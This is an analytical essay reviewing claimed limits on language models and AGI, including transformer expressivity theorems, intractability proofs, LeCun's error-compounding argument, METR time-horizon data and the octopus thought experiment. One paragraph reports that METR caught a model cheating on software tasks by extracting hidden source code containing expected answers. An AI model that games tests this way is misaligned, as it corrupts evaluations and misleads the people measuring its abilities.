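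The theorem also doesn't give a length at which every transformer fails. If the usual belief is right, each transformer has some puzzle length it cannot handle, but a deeper transformer may handle that length easily. If a model needs two layers for each round of merging, it can handle 1,024 swaps with 20 layers and about a million with 40. Builders who add layers as they scale can therefore raise the limit very quickly. The theorem also covers only exact solutions, so a model that is right in nearly every case doesn't contradict it.

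Merrill and Sabharwal trace the limit to the way transformers process all tokens at the same time, which also makes them practical to train at a huge scale. They speculate that any equally parallel architecture would have similar limits. If so, sceptics can't count on a rival architecture to avoid the problem unless its builders accept slower training.

### What chain of thought adds

The 2022 theorem doesn't cover a model that reads its own output, as every chatbot does. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that the number of tokens such a model may write before answering determines what it can solve. In the cup puzzle, the model can write down the ball's position after each swap. To work out the next position, it needs only the last one and the next swap, which is easy in one pass.

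| Intermediate tokens, for an input of n tokens | Rough number if n = 1,000 | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | 10 | Slightly more at most |
| About n | 1,000 | Also the cup puzzle, and anything else that needs only a fixed number of internal states |
| A fixed power of n | 1,000,000 for n² | Exactly the problems in P, if the power can be as high as the problem needs |

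To prove what longer chains add, Merrill and Sabharwal designed a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The machine's head moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. For each step, the transformer writes one token that records the symbol written and the direction of the move. To find out which symbol is under the head, it adds up the earlier moves to get the head's position, finds the head's last visit there, and reads the symbol written then. Imitating t steps therefore takes t tokens. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, researchers have since proved that a transformer with the usual kind of attention can imitate any Turing machine if nothing limits the length of its chain.

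Builders can also add steps by running the same layers repeatedly before the model outputs a token. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites results that these looped transformers can do any deterministic computation that chain of thought can, with as many repetitions as chain of thought has steps.

These results answer part of the argument that language models can't plan. An LLM takes the same time for each token however hard the question is, as Kambhampati's group objected, but it can write more tokens for a harder question. The 2022 paper lists AI planning among the problems that are probably too hard for a single pass, and the models that later planned well were trained to write long chains of thought.

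But the results only show that suitable weights exist. Merrill and Sabharwal constructed theirs by hand, using an idealised form of attention and a small change to the standard design, and training might never find similar weights. They also expect very long chains of thought to require too much computation to be practical. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe relating such theorems to the behaviour of trained models as a central challenge. Nobody has shown that general intelligence requires solving a problem outside P, so the limit that remains even with chain of thought may be irrelevant to it.

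### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

Cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij of Radboud University, Olivia Guest and four co-authors claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024) to have proved that nobody can build a human-like mind by machine learning in any realistic amount of time. In the abstract, they call creating human-like cognition "intrinsically computationally intractable" and describe the AI systems of the near future as "at best decoys". They want researchers to use AI to formulate theories of the mind and to stop trying to build one.

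They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She has a way of drawing examples from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation s with what a person did in it. She also has a limit K on the length of the program she may produce. With a probability that isn't negligible, she has to find a program A, no longer than K, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of those that would be human-like in situation s, and n is the size of the problem. The fraction is the success rate of a random guess. The margin ε may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. If 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours suit a situation, a random guess succeeds 1% of the time, and program A only has to do slightly better. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning. Their theorem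 is that it is intractable, meaning that no method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. This would be a powerful result because the target is so low.

Their proof connects AI-by-Learning to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives strings of n bits, each labelled 0 or 1, with a guarantee that either some short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than chance. The solver must determine which is true. Shuichi Hirahara's 2022 work implies that this is intractable, on the usual assumption that no fast method exists for NP-hard problems.

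Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. Someone could give it the labelled strings, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours. If a perfect program existed, her method would find a program that beats chance, and fresh examples would confirm it. If no perfect program existed, her method couldn't find one that beats chance. Her method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. No method can do that, so she cannot have a fast method for AI-by-Learning.

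Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the meaning of D changes during the argument. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, it can be any distribution that an efficient process can generate. Dr Ingenia's method was supposed to work on human behaviour, and it may be useless on arbitrary labelled strings, which lack much of the structure that human behaviour has. For instance, a program that predicts human chess moves can ignore illegal ones.

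The proof therefore shows only that no fast method can learn every distribution of this kind, and a version of that result has been known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular logic puzzle hard because puzzles of its general type are hard. Deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to make it true is very hard in general, but easy when each clause has only two terms.

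According to Guerzhoy, the paper and a post on X by van Rooij both stress that the proof uses only distributions that an efficient process can generate. Blanc, Koch and colleagues proved that this kind of restriction can make a learning task easy even when it requires exponentially many examples in general. But the restriction doesn't make the conclusion about people follow. It still allows cryptographic hashes, which a short program can compute efficiently but which scramble their input in a way designed to be practically impossible to reverse. Nobody has shown that human behaviour is anything like that. Neerlandistiek (2024), reporting on a talk by van Rooij, gave the theorem with the condition "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Engineers make such assumptions whenever they choose a network that suits their data.

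Someone might try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, including encryption by hand, so some human behaviour is unlearnable. Guerzhoy replies that people would need pen and paper for this. If the data include their working, a machine may be able to learn the method from it. If the data leave out the working and the secret key, no person could predict the coded messages either, so the task has little to do with intelligence. He doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable. A valid proof that it isn't would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has.

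### Can mathematics model a mind?

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make a broader claim that covers every machine, not just those that learn from examples. They argued for it in their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* and restated the argument in October 2026 in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism, which lives among other complex systems. Landgrebe and Smith hold that mathematics can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes, so no program can reproduce what those systems do.

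The formal core of their argument is that complex systems are non-ergodic. A process X is ergodic, in the sense they use, if its average over a long time in one case equals its average over all possible cases:

lim (T→∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X]

They illustrate the opposite with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a fair coin flip multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6. The mean of the two factors is 1.05, so the average wealth of a very large group of players grows by 5% a round. But a single player who keeps playing will win about half the rounds, and one win and one loss together multiply her money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. She therefore loses about 5% a round, since √0.9 is about 0.949. If everyone starts with $100, then after 100 rounds the expected wealth is about $13,000, because a few players win enormous amounts, while the typical player has about 50 cents.

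Landgrebe and Smith connect this to how machine learning models generalise. Training reduces a model's average error on a set of examples. Statistical theory guarantees similarly low error on new cases only if they come from the same distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings keep producing situations outside that distribution, so a model's past accuracy does not guarantee that it will stay accurate.

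This is a real problem for machine learning, but non-ergodicity doesn't make a process impossible to model. Peters's gamble is non-ergodic, and a few lines of arithmetic describe it completely. Or suppose someone picks at random between a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time, then tosses it forever. The long-run share of heads will be 90% or 10%, never the overall mean of 50%, so the process is non-ergodic. Yet after a dozen tosses, anyone can tell which coin it is and predict well from then on. Landgrebe and Smith accept that Peters's gamble is much simpler than a real complex system. But then some other feature of complex systems must make them impossible to model mathematically, and they offer no theorem about that feature. Nor does the lack of a guarantee that a model will succeed prove that it will fail.

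Landgrebe and Smith answer two theoretical objections. One comes from the universal approximation theorems, which show that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded, closed domain as closely as desired. If intelligent behaviour is such a function, some network can produce it. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorems cover only fixed functions on limited domains and don't show that training would find the right weights, and that intelligent behaviour may not be a stable function. The point about training is correct, and it also applies to the theorems about chain of thought. Landgrebe and Smith also concede that the obstacle isn't what networks can represent.

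The other objection is that the brain is a physical system and a computer can simulate any physical system. David Deutsch proposed a principle of this kind for quantum computers in 1985. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the principle is a conjecture, and that a simulation would need the equations and the initial state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, which nobody could measure. They add that even an exact copy of one brain wouldn't be a model that predicts an open environment. This last reply doesn't answer the objection, because the original brain can't predict its environment in that sense either, and the copy would only have to cope as well as the original. The practical difficulty is a good reason not to expect AGI from a particle-by-particle simulation, but hardly anyone is trying to build AGI that way.

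In reply to Deutsch's principle, Landgrebe and Smith say that a simulation could be possible in principle even if, as they claim, the necessary models are unobtainable in practice. This claim is weaker than the "mathematically impossible" of their abstract. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, found the same shift between a stronger and a weaker claim in the first edition of their book. Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university in Buffalo, distinguishes the claim that no currently known mathematics can model complex systems from the claim that no mathematics ever could. He argues that the book asserts the stronger claim but supports only the weaker one. Landgrebe and Smith compare their result to the proof that no program can decide whether any given program halts, but they give no such proof. To argue that new mathematics is impossible,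 they rely on the opinions of Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus, yet their descendants invented it.

Rapaport also denies that AGI needs a perfect model of anything. A self-driving car only has to be as safe as a human driver. People get by with incomplete knowledge of the world, and a mind that tried to take in everything would be unable to act. He compares Landgrebe and Smith's argument to saying that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough. This is a strong reply to their claim about all machines, but it offers little support for optimism about language models, because Rapaport thinks their book shows, at most, that statistical learning with neural networks will not be enough by itself. He expects AGI to need symbolic methods as well.

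Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail evaluations that use non-ergodic data, keep that data out of training, renew it continually and are hard for developers to optimise for. They expect this because they think machines cannot cope with sequences of tokens that are absent from their training material. Taken literally, that is already false, because Gemini 3.1 Pro solved most of the new planning problems that Corrêa and colleagues had disguised with random strings. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that a planning problem has fixed rules and that they meant open-ended situations. In that case, a machine that handled such situations for months as reliably as a competent person ought to refute their claim.

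But they are also confident that nobody can design an evaluation that detects such reliability without developers optimising for it. If a machine passed, they could blame the evaluation, as they now do with some justification for several popular benchmarks. If they hold that no pass could count against their view, they can't reasonably count failures as evidence for it.

### Can anyone certify a general intelligence?

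In January 2026, Angshul Majumdar argued in *The Relativity of AGI* that no program can correctly determine, for every agent, whether the agent's code makes it generally intelligent relative to a given distribution of tasks, measure of performance and budget of resources. His proof uses Rice's theorem of 1953. If a property depends only on what programs do, and some programs have it while others don't, then no program can decide for every program whether it has the property.

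This follows from Alan Turing's work on the halting problem. If a certifier existed, we could use it to find out whether any program H ever stops. We would write a new program that first runs H and, once H has stopped, behaves exactly like a known AGI. The new program is generally intelligent if H stops, but never gets past running H if it doesn't, so we could learn whether H stops by checking the new program with the certifier. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every H, so the certifier cannot exist.

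This isn't a limit claim, because the proof assumes that at least one agent meets the definition of AGI. If none could, a program could certify agents correctly by always answering "no". Majumdar instead concludes that no system can reliably certify its own general intelligence or that of a successor it designs. He considers plans for self-improving AI ill-posed if they depend on such certificates, but he grants that empirical progress remains meaningful.

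Majumdar's proof also has a gap. Rice's theorem covers programs that may run for ever, but his agents must by definition stay within a budget of time and memory. With a fixed time limit, the argument using H no longer works, because a certifier can run the new program until its time is up and see what it does. If the limit is a fixed number of steps, an agent can read only a limited amount of input, so the number of cases to check is finite. Checking them all would take impractically long, but the problem is still decidable.

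Even if the theorem holds, people who test AI don't need a certifier, because they want to know about one system rather than every possible program, and they can accept a small risk of error. Programmers often prove that a particular program halts, even though no program can decide this for all programs. To judge one system, testers can use a random sample from an agreed pool of tasks, except in borderline cases. If the standard allows failure on 1% of tasks, a modest sample can't distinguish an agent that fails on 0.99% from one that fails on 1.01%, so testers should leave a gap between a clear pass and a clear fail.

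### Do the proofs rule out too much?

Guerzhoy shows that van Rooij and colleagues' argument must contain a mistake, without first locating it. He replaces human behaviour with the labels of the photographs in ImageNet, a large image collection. The proof doesn't use any fact about human behaviour, so it would equally imply that learning to label those photographs is intractable. But a neural network learned to label them well in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning whether an image is brighter or darker than medium grey. The same check works for other limit claims, because an argument that rules out something machines or people can already do contains a mistake.

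Dr Ingenia's target requires only that predictions be better than a random guess, and language models already predict the next word of human writing far better than that. No single success contradicts a theorem about how difficulty grows with n, but the proof gives no reason to expect writing to be easier than other behaviour. Children also learn human behaviour from examples, within a few years. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that children are born with brains suited to the task. In that case, engineers could look for a network suited to it too, and the proof doesn't show that they won't find one.

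Rice's theorem applies to much simpler abilities than general intelligence. No program can decide, for every program, whether that program adds two numbers correctly. But calculators do add correctly, and engineers can prove that a particular adding circuit works. If human behaviour is computable, Majumdar's argument would also apply to people, and lacking a certificate would not make them less intelligent.

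Landgrebe and Smith count all of inanimate nature, which includes the weather, among the complex systems. If a machine needed a complete mathematical model to deal with a complex system, it couldn't forecast the weather. They accept that partial models can be useful, and give how language models handle syntax as an example, but they then need to explain why partial models could never add up to human-level ability. The brain is a harder case for them. They are materialists, and they say that the brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, which is what they call intelligence. So at least one physical system can do this, and evolution produced it without a mathematical model of anything. They would answer that a trained network, unlike a brain, is itself a mathematical model. But training can produce that model without engineers first writing it down or understanding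 it, and whether it is good enough has to be tested.

Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem covers only a single pass, so it doesn't rule out anything that transformers have been shown to do. Their 2023 paper cites experiments in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 failed on problems inspired by this kind of theory. But if the limit ruled out human-level intelligence, it would rule out people too. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond, so someone who answers within half a second has time for a chain of only a hundred or so neural steps. Nobody can tell at a glance from a list of 1,000 swaps where the ball is. People go through the list and keep track of the ball, and a transformer with a chain of thought can do the same.

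## Limit claims that rest on how language models are trained

The theorems about transformers don't establish whether training will find suitable weights, so sceptics can accept the theorems and still argue that training limits the models. They usually argue either that a model that generates text one token at a time must accumulate errors, or that a model trained on text can't learn what the text is about.

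### Do errors pile up with length?

LeCun put the first argument on a slide at New York University in September 2025, in a talk that declared "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed". Autoregressive means that the model produces each token from the tokens before it, including those it has written itself. According to PPC Land, a trade site for marketers, the slide supposed that each new token has some probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. If the errors are independent, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

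P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 0.001, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct about 37% of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens about 0.005% of the time. LeCun called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions the assumptions that e is the same at every position, that errors are independent, and that the model never recovers from an error.

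The assumption about recovery matters most. Suppose a model that is on track goes wrong with probability e at each token, and one that has gone wrong recovers with probability r. If p is the probability that the model is on track now, the probability one token later is p(1 − e) + (1 − p)r. The two are equal when p = r/(r + e), and the probability settles at that value as the answer gets longer. With e = 0.001 and r = 0.01, it settles at 91%.

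The last column of the table covers an intermediate case, where the model repairs 99 out of every 100 errors immediately and can never repair the other one.

| Tokens | No repair | Repair with r = 0.01 | 1 error in 100 is beyond repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 94% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 91% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 91% | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 0 | 91% | 0.005% |

A model that can correct its errors can manage outputs that would otherwise be hopelessly long. But if even a few errors are permanent, the exponential decline in its chance of success returns at greater lengths. A model can redo a wrong step in a calculation, but some errors, such as sending an email by mistake, can't be undone.

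LeCun could reply that his e counts only permanent errors, because an answer that later tokens can still correct has not left the set of correct answers. Then e may be far smaller than the rate of visible errors, and it need not stay constant. If e is 1/4 at the first token, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third, and so on, the chance of a correct answer falls towards 50% but never below it, however long the answer is. These numbers are artificial, but a bad choice of method at the start of a proof usually does more damage than a bad choice of word at the end. For the chance to fall exponentially, e has to stay above some fixed positive value indefinitely, and nothing in the formula implies that it will.

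Reasoning models are hard to reconcile with a value of e like 0.001. When ARC Prize tested the preview of o3, it used about 56,000 tokens per sample. At e = 0.001, the chance of producing that many tokens without a permanent error is less than one in 10²⁴. For a 50% chance, e would have to be about one in 80,000. Yet the chains of thought, at least those that DeepSeek-R1 shows its users, are full of false starts and corrections, so most slips must be repairable. OpenAI also raised its models' scores by training them to write more before answering, which should have lowered the scores if e were fixed.

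The formula would also apply to LeCun's alternative. In *Yann LeCun*, an early 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he described how a machine could plan with a model of the world. It would simulate several courses of action, take the first step of the best one, and then plan again from where it ended up. Planning again corrects errors, and without it a robot would drift off course too. A language model that runs its own code, reads the error message and edits the code does something similar. Miranda therefore thinks the important difference may be between systems with and without a checker, rather than between autoregressive models and the energy-based models LeCun prefers, which score whole answers. Miranda proposes measuring which formula fits such systems better but reports no results.

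### The argument on long tasks

The best-known data on long tasks come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. It gives AI agents, which are models with software that lets them act, a set of mostly software-related tasks and compares their success with the time human experts need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured in human time, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which the predicted success rate is 80%.

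Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human time. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens, and it gives each agent a half-life, as a radioactive substance has:

chance of success on a task of length t = (1/2)^(t/T), where T is the 50% horizon

If a model has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. For every model, the 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322 times the 50% horizon.

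Researchers have since measured or estimated this ratio for several models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, reported that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) fitted curves to METR's data, and the ratio for two later models can be calculated from those curves.

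| | 80% horizon divided by 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Constant failure rate (Ord's prediction) | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 (from Zhao's curve) | 0.29 |
| o3 (from Zhao's curve) | 0.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (15 minutes against 59) | 0.25 |
| Range given by Kwa and colleagues | 0.17 to 0.25 |

Ord considered 0.25 close enough to 0.32, given the noise. But all the measured ratios fall on the same side of the prediction, so success declines more gradually than it would at a constant failure rate. Models do worse than predicted on tasks shorter than their 50% horizon and better on longer ones.

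In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption that the failure rate is constant. Gus Hamilton had fitted a curve with one more adjustable number, k. The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton found values of about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. On a task four times as long as the 50% horizon, a constant rate gives a 6% chance of success, k = 0.6 gives 20%, and k = 0.37 gives 31%. If agents behave this way, LeCun's formula is too pessimistic for long tasks, though agents' success still drops faster than people's as tasks get longer.

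Differences between tasks could also explain the gradual decline. Suppose that at every length, an agent never fails on half the tasks and fails at a constant rate on the other half. Its overall success then levels off at 50% as tasks get longer, and someone who sees only the overall curve will think the agent becomes more reliable as it works. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao proved that no curve of the kind METR fits can rule out a failure rate that *rises* within each task, however precisely METR measures the curve.

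Zhao gets around this by comparing repeated attempts at the same task. If each task has its own constant failure rate, then succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task, even if some tasks are much harder than others. But by Zhao's median estimates for the leading models, two successes at a one-hour task are as likely as one success at a task of only 79 to 86 minutes, depending on the version of METR's data. So the failure rate seems to rise as tasks get longer. Errors may make further errors more likely, or long tasks may be harder than their human times suggest, and METR's data can't distinguish between these explanations. Zhao found no clear evidence for any model that the failure rate falls during a task. His result depends on assumptions that he says the data can't verify, and in the newer version of the data, the leading models' results are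 no longer clear if he uses only tasks that people were timed on.

Experimenters can get more direct evidence by making the same kind of task longer. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) did this with 10,664 runs and compared three curves for how accuracy declines with length. LeCun's curve, in which each extra step multiplies the chance of success by the same factor, fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the others, accuracy stayed high up to some length and then dropped sharply.

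LeCun is right, then, that errors accumulate. But his conclusion also requires that the error rate cannot fall far enough for long tasks, and the evidence so far is against that. If we use Ord's constant rate as a rough guide, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failure rate in early 2025 was about 1.2% per minute of the time a person would take. METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. Relying on a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. A 50% horizon of 40 hours corresponds to a failure rate of about 0.03% per minute, a fortieth of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, although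 METR added longer tasks between the two measurements.

These horizons are very uncertain. METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Depending on how METR scores the cheating, that model's horizon ranges from 11.3 to more than 270 hours (The Decoder, *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*). At that time, only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more. Even so, the lowest of these figures is several times the 59 minutes of early 2025.

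The kind of task matters more to the argument than the noise does. METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers that a program can check, so an agent can often detect its mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read samples of failed runs and found that newer models adapted to their mistakes much better than an older GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that hadn't worked. But agents still struggled where they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information. Faisal reports that in November no model reached METR's standard on work that calls for judgment. In the repair model, r is high where the environment reveals errors and low where it doesn't. A sceptic could build a better limit claim on this difference than on the length of the answer.

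Very high reliability is also unproven. For a model with a 40-hour horizon, a constant failure rate implies 99% success on tasks of up to 35 minutes. With k = 0.6, that limit falls to two minutes. Ord says the data don't favour either of the two leading curves, which can differ by a factor of 20 at this level. Nobody therefore knows how close agents are to the reliability that much useful work needs.

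### Can text alone teach meaning or physics?

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published the best-known version of the other argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They distinguished form, the marks or sounds of a language, from meaning, which they defined as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. Such intentions are usually about something outside language. They wrote that a system trained only on form "has a priori no way to learn meaning".

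They illustrated this with a story about two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is excellent at spotting patterns, and it learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place, which works well for small talk. Later, A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks how B got on with it. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, so it can only reply with something vague and friendly. Finally, a bear attacks A. She has only some sticks and asks how to defend herself, but the octopus can't help her.

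Bender and Koller tried the bear message on GPT-2, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and got nonsense. GPT-2 also failed to complete "Three plus five equals", and they argued that this was beyond any pure language model. That prediction was already wrong when their paper appeared at a conference in July 2020. In May, OpenAI had described GPT-3, which learned from text alone. With a few worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right and about 80% of three-digit ones. OpenAI's researchers searched the training data for the three-digit additions and found fewer than 1% of them, so the model had not simply memorised the answers.

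Later models also give sensible advice about the bear, but this is weak evidence because the web contains plenty of advice about bears, while the octopus had only two people's conversation to learn from. The catapult is a better test because it is new and A describes it only in words. The disguised planning problems of Corrêa and colleagues are similarly unfamiliar, and DeepSeek-R1, which learned from text without images, solved about a quarter of them. Bender and Koller could object that R1 learned from more than form, because it also practised on problems with checked answers.

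None of these results affects their central thesis. If meaning is by definition a link to intentions about the world, then a system that never had access to such links hasn't learned meaning, whatever it writes. But such a system might still pass every test of human-level ability, so the thesis alone doesn't limit what a system can do. A sceptic who wants to claim a limit has to add that some tasks require meaning in this sense. Bender and Koller did add this about arithmetic, and they turned out to be wrong.

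Bender and Koller were wrong partly because text carries traces of whatever produced it. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "D3, C5". They never gave it the rules or showed it a board, yet it learned to choose legal moves almost always. The researchers found that the network had learned to encode the state of the board in its internal activity. When they altered that encoding, the model chose moves that were legal on the altered board. Bender and Koller could still say, correctly, that the model doesn't know what a disc is, but it didn't need to know that to play by the rules.

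LeCun's argument about text is easier to test because it concerns information rather than meaning. In the 2022 interview, he described putting an object on a table and pushing the table. Everyone knows that the object will move too, but he believed that "there's no text in the world" that explains this. He concluded that a machine that learned from text, even a "GPT 5000", would never learn it.

ChatGPT soon answered this question correctly. A correct answer is now poor evidence, because transcripts of the interview are on the web and models may have been trained on them. But the first step of LeCun's argument was doubtful from the start, because many texts can imply a fact that none of them states. Millions of sentences mention people who carry drinks on trays or read on trains, and they would make no sense if objects stayed behind whenever the surface under them moved. A fairer test would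 use new situations in which the answer varies, such as a marble on a table that someone jerks sideways, or a plate on a tablecloth that someone whips away.

LeCun also compares how much data children and language models take in, but this argument has become weaker over the years. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he estimated that a four-year-old has taken in 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, at about 20 megabytes per second. That was 50 times the 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text used to train a model. According to PPC Land, his slides of September 2025 gave 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes for the child and 0.9 × 10¹⁴ for the model. The difference fell to about 20% because he used a lower figure for the child and a higher one for the text.

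Bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn, because successive moments of vision are nearly identical, while successive sentences usually aren't. Children born blind learn, from much less data, that things on a table move with it. LeCun may still be right that watching the world teaches some skills that reading can't. Controlling a hand is a likely example, which people can test by letting a text-trained model operate a robot. But that would be a limit on particular physical skills, whereas he said in 2022 that no machine trained on text would even know what happens to an object on a table when the table moves.

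### Predictions from the training objective

Tom McCoy and colleagues, mostly at Princeton, used the training objective more successfully. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), they asked what mistakes to expect from a system that learned by predicting text. They concluded that it should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant.

One of their tasks was a simple cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "stay" becomes "fgnl". Anyone who knows the rule can decode a strange sentence as reliably as an ordinary one. But a model that predicts text weighs two things, as Bayes' rule describes:

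P(output given input) is proportional to P(input given output) × P(output)

The first factor measures how well a decoding fits the cipher, and the second measures how common it is as text. If the model put all its probability on the correct rule, only the right decoding would fit and the second factor wouldn't matter. But if the right decoding fits ten times better than a wrong one that is a hundred times more common, the model will give the wrong one ten times the probability of the right one.

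GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words and 13% when it was improbable. Other tasks showed the same pattern, and the models also did better on common tasks than on rare variants that were no harder. Accuracy could easily have been equal, in which case McCoy and colleagues' account of the models would have been wrong.

McCoy and colleagues repeated the study in 2024 with o1, whose training also rewarded correct answers. If the sensitivity to probability came only from predicting text, this training should have weakened it. o1 did far better overall and improved most on rare variants of tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. But its accuracy on ciphers dropped from over 90% for the most probable answers to about 50% for the least probable ones, and it wrote longer chains of thought for improbable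 answers. They concluded that training for reasoning reduces the effect but may not remove it.

This is good evidence that the training objective affects which tasks are hard for a model. It isn't a limit claim, since McCoy and colleagues didn't say that any task was out of reach. A model can also avoid the problem by writing a two-line program to undo the cipher. People are influenced by probability too when they read, which is why they overlook misprints. The work is still a better example for sceptics to follow than the octopus or the pushed table, because it predicts a difference in accuracy that anyone can measure again on each new model. The prediction can therefore be partly right, and changes in the size of the difference show whether the weakness is going away.

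### "It only predicts the next token"

Many sceptics argue that a language model can't reason or understand because it is only trained to predict the next token. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner call this the redescription fallacy, which is denying that a system has some ability merely because its workings can be described in simpler terms. By the same logic, a piano couldn't produce harmony because it is only a set of hammers that hit strings, and a brain couldn't think because it is only a set of neurons that fire.

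The argument may describe the model accurately, but it lacks the premise that nothing that predicts tokens can do the thing in question. Li's Othello model predicted only the next move, and it did so by keeping track of the board. Predicting the last line of a correct calculation is easiest for a system that can do the calculation. The objective determines which outputs training rewards, but the mechanism that produces those outputs can be almost anything the network can represent. Similarly, natural selection favoured traits that left more descendants, and it produced brains that can prove theorems.

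LeCun doesn't make the mistake of ruling out intelligence because a system is trained to predict. He told Fridman in 2022 that it was "quite possible that intelligence is just statistics", of a particular kind, and he called filling in missing parts of the data "our best shot" at intelligent machines. He objected to learning from text, and wanted machines to learn by predicting video. Optimists can make the opposite mistake of assuming that a given model reasons because token prediction could produce reasoning. Showing that it does reason requires looking inside the network, as Li and colleagues did, or testing it on problems that shortcuts can't solve.

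A sceptic can best answer Millière and Buckner by supplying the missing premise, by naming a property that every general intelligence needs and showing that the training can't produce it. Bakshi (2026), who works at a law firm in New Delhi, attempts this for 23 properties in *What General Intelligence Requires*. He includes a property only if any general intelligence would need it, it doesn't follow from another on the list, and at least two independent fields of research support it. One of them is symbol grounding, the connection between a system's symbols and the things they stand for. Bakshi argues for it from AI research, anthropology, law and economics. For instance, an agent whose words have no connection to a shared world couldn't serve as a witness or make a contract, and markets couldn't rely on what it reported.

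Bakshi's main thesis is that these properties belong to different levels of description, and that nobody can reduce one level to another. A theory of contracts, for example, isn't a theory of neurons. He infers that neither a single advance in architecture nor scaling alone can produce general intelligence, because progress at one level isn't in itself progress at the others. This argument avoids the redescription fallacy because it doesn't rely on a low-level description of the model. It also explains how a model could keep improving on benchmarks without getting closer to general intelligence, if the benchmarks cover only a few of the 23 properties.

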